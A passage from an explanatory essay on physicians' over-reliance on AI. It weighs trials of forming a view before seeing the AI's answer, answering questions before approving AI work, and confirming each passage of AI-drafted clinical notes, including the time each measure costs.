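Both groups did better than physicians using only conventional sources, who scored 75%. The overall difference between the two groups could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most to a patient, physicians who saw the AI's view first scored 8.9 points higher than the other group, a difference that is less likely to be due to chance.

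The trial tested only part of the argument for forming a view first, although its result seems to count against the practice. Committing to an answer first is supposed to help most when the AI is wrong, but the researchers planted no errors. The AI averaged 87% on these cases by itself, so anything that drew physicians towards its answers would tend to raise their scores.

The AI in the trial was supposed to give an independent opinion, but in the physician-first group it had already seen the physician's answers. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time in that group, compared with 3% when the AI went first. Everett and colleagues suggest that the AI was anchoring on the physician. If so, a doctor who made a mistake might get a second opinion that repeated it.

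Designers could avoid this by having the AI write its draft before it receives the doctor's view, and hiding the draft until the doctor has finished. An ambient scribe could do this without making anyone wait, because the doctor could list the three or four facts the note must contain while the scribe drafted it. Software could then check the draft for those facts.

The extra time is harder to avoid. Six physicians in the physician-first group didn't follow the instructions for every case, and excluding them raised the extra time from 57 seconds per case to 92. At 20 patients a day, even 57 seconds per patient would add 19 minutes, more than three times what the Nabla scribe saved a physician who spent an hour a day on notes. Listing a few facts should take much less time than working out a full diagnosis, but it would still use up some of the time saved.

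### Questions before approval

Another approach is to make people answer questions about the AI's work before they approve it. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) describe earlier research in which such steps reduced over-reliance on AI, although the most effective ones tended to frustrate people.

In one experiment, 214 people recruited online reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the AI's plan, another had to say what would happen if a step in the plan changed, and a third did both. A control group did neither.

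People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work less often than people who considered a changed step. But none of the three groups differed clearly from the control group, so the experiment doesn't show that asking questions was better than asking none. After adjustment for differences between participants, the assumptions group had lower odds of judging the work correctly than the control group, the reverse of the unadjusted result.

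The questions didn't make the work feel significantly harder. Participants thought the question about a changed step was the more helpful one, although the people who answered it accepted the most faulty work. As with the Accenture warnings, users were poor judges of what helped them.

Tao and colleagues had clearer success when they required students to give reasons for their decisions, but those students took much longer. A student revising one proposal may not mind the extra time, but a doctor with 20 notes to sign probably would.

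CORA's physicians had to answer first and then rate every cited passage, but they still abandoned most of their right answers when a passage seemed to support a wrong one. The question "Does this passage support the answer?" may have encouraged them to look for agreement. Asking "What would have to be in this passage to prove the answer?" might work better, but Chanda and colleagues didn't compare different questions.

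### Confirming each passage

The strictest version would require a doctor to confirm every passage of a draft against its source before signing. No published trial seems to have tested this on clinical notes. Repeated confirmation can become automatic, and the closest evidence is discouraging, because Tao's students were no less likely to accept everything when they decided on each item separately.

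Checking every sentence would also take a lot of time. If a note has 40 sentences and each takes five seconds to check, the doctor needs more than three minutes per note, or over an hour for 20 patients. She could also confirm all 40 sentences without noticing that the note left something out.

A hospital could instead require confirmation only for the statements that would do most harm if wrong, such as those about medicines, doses, allergies and which side of the body to operate on. If a typical note had six such statements, checking each for five seconds would take half a minute. The doctor could also enter the doses herself before seeing the software's, so that she had to know them rather than recognise them. The software would then interrupt her only when the two doses differed.

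Requiring doctors to confirm the doses would catch a wrong dose only if they remembered or looked up the right one. The rest of the note would still get only an ordinary reading, and doctors might read it less carefully once they had confirmed the doses. A trial to test this would have to plant errors in both parts of the note and compare doctors who had to confirm the doses with doctors who did not.
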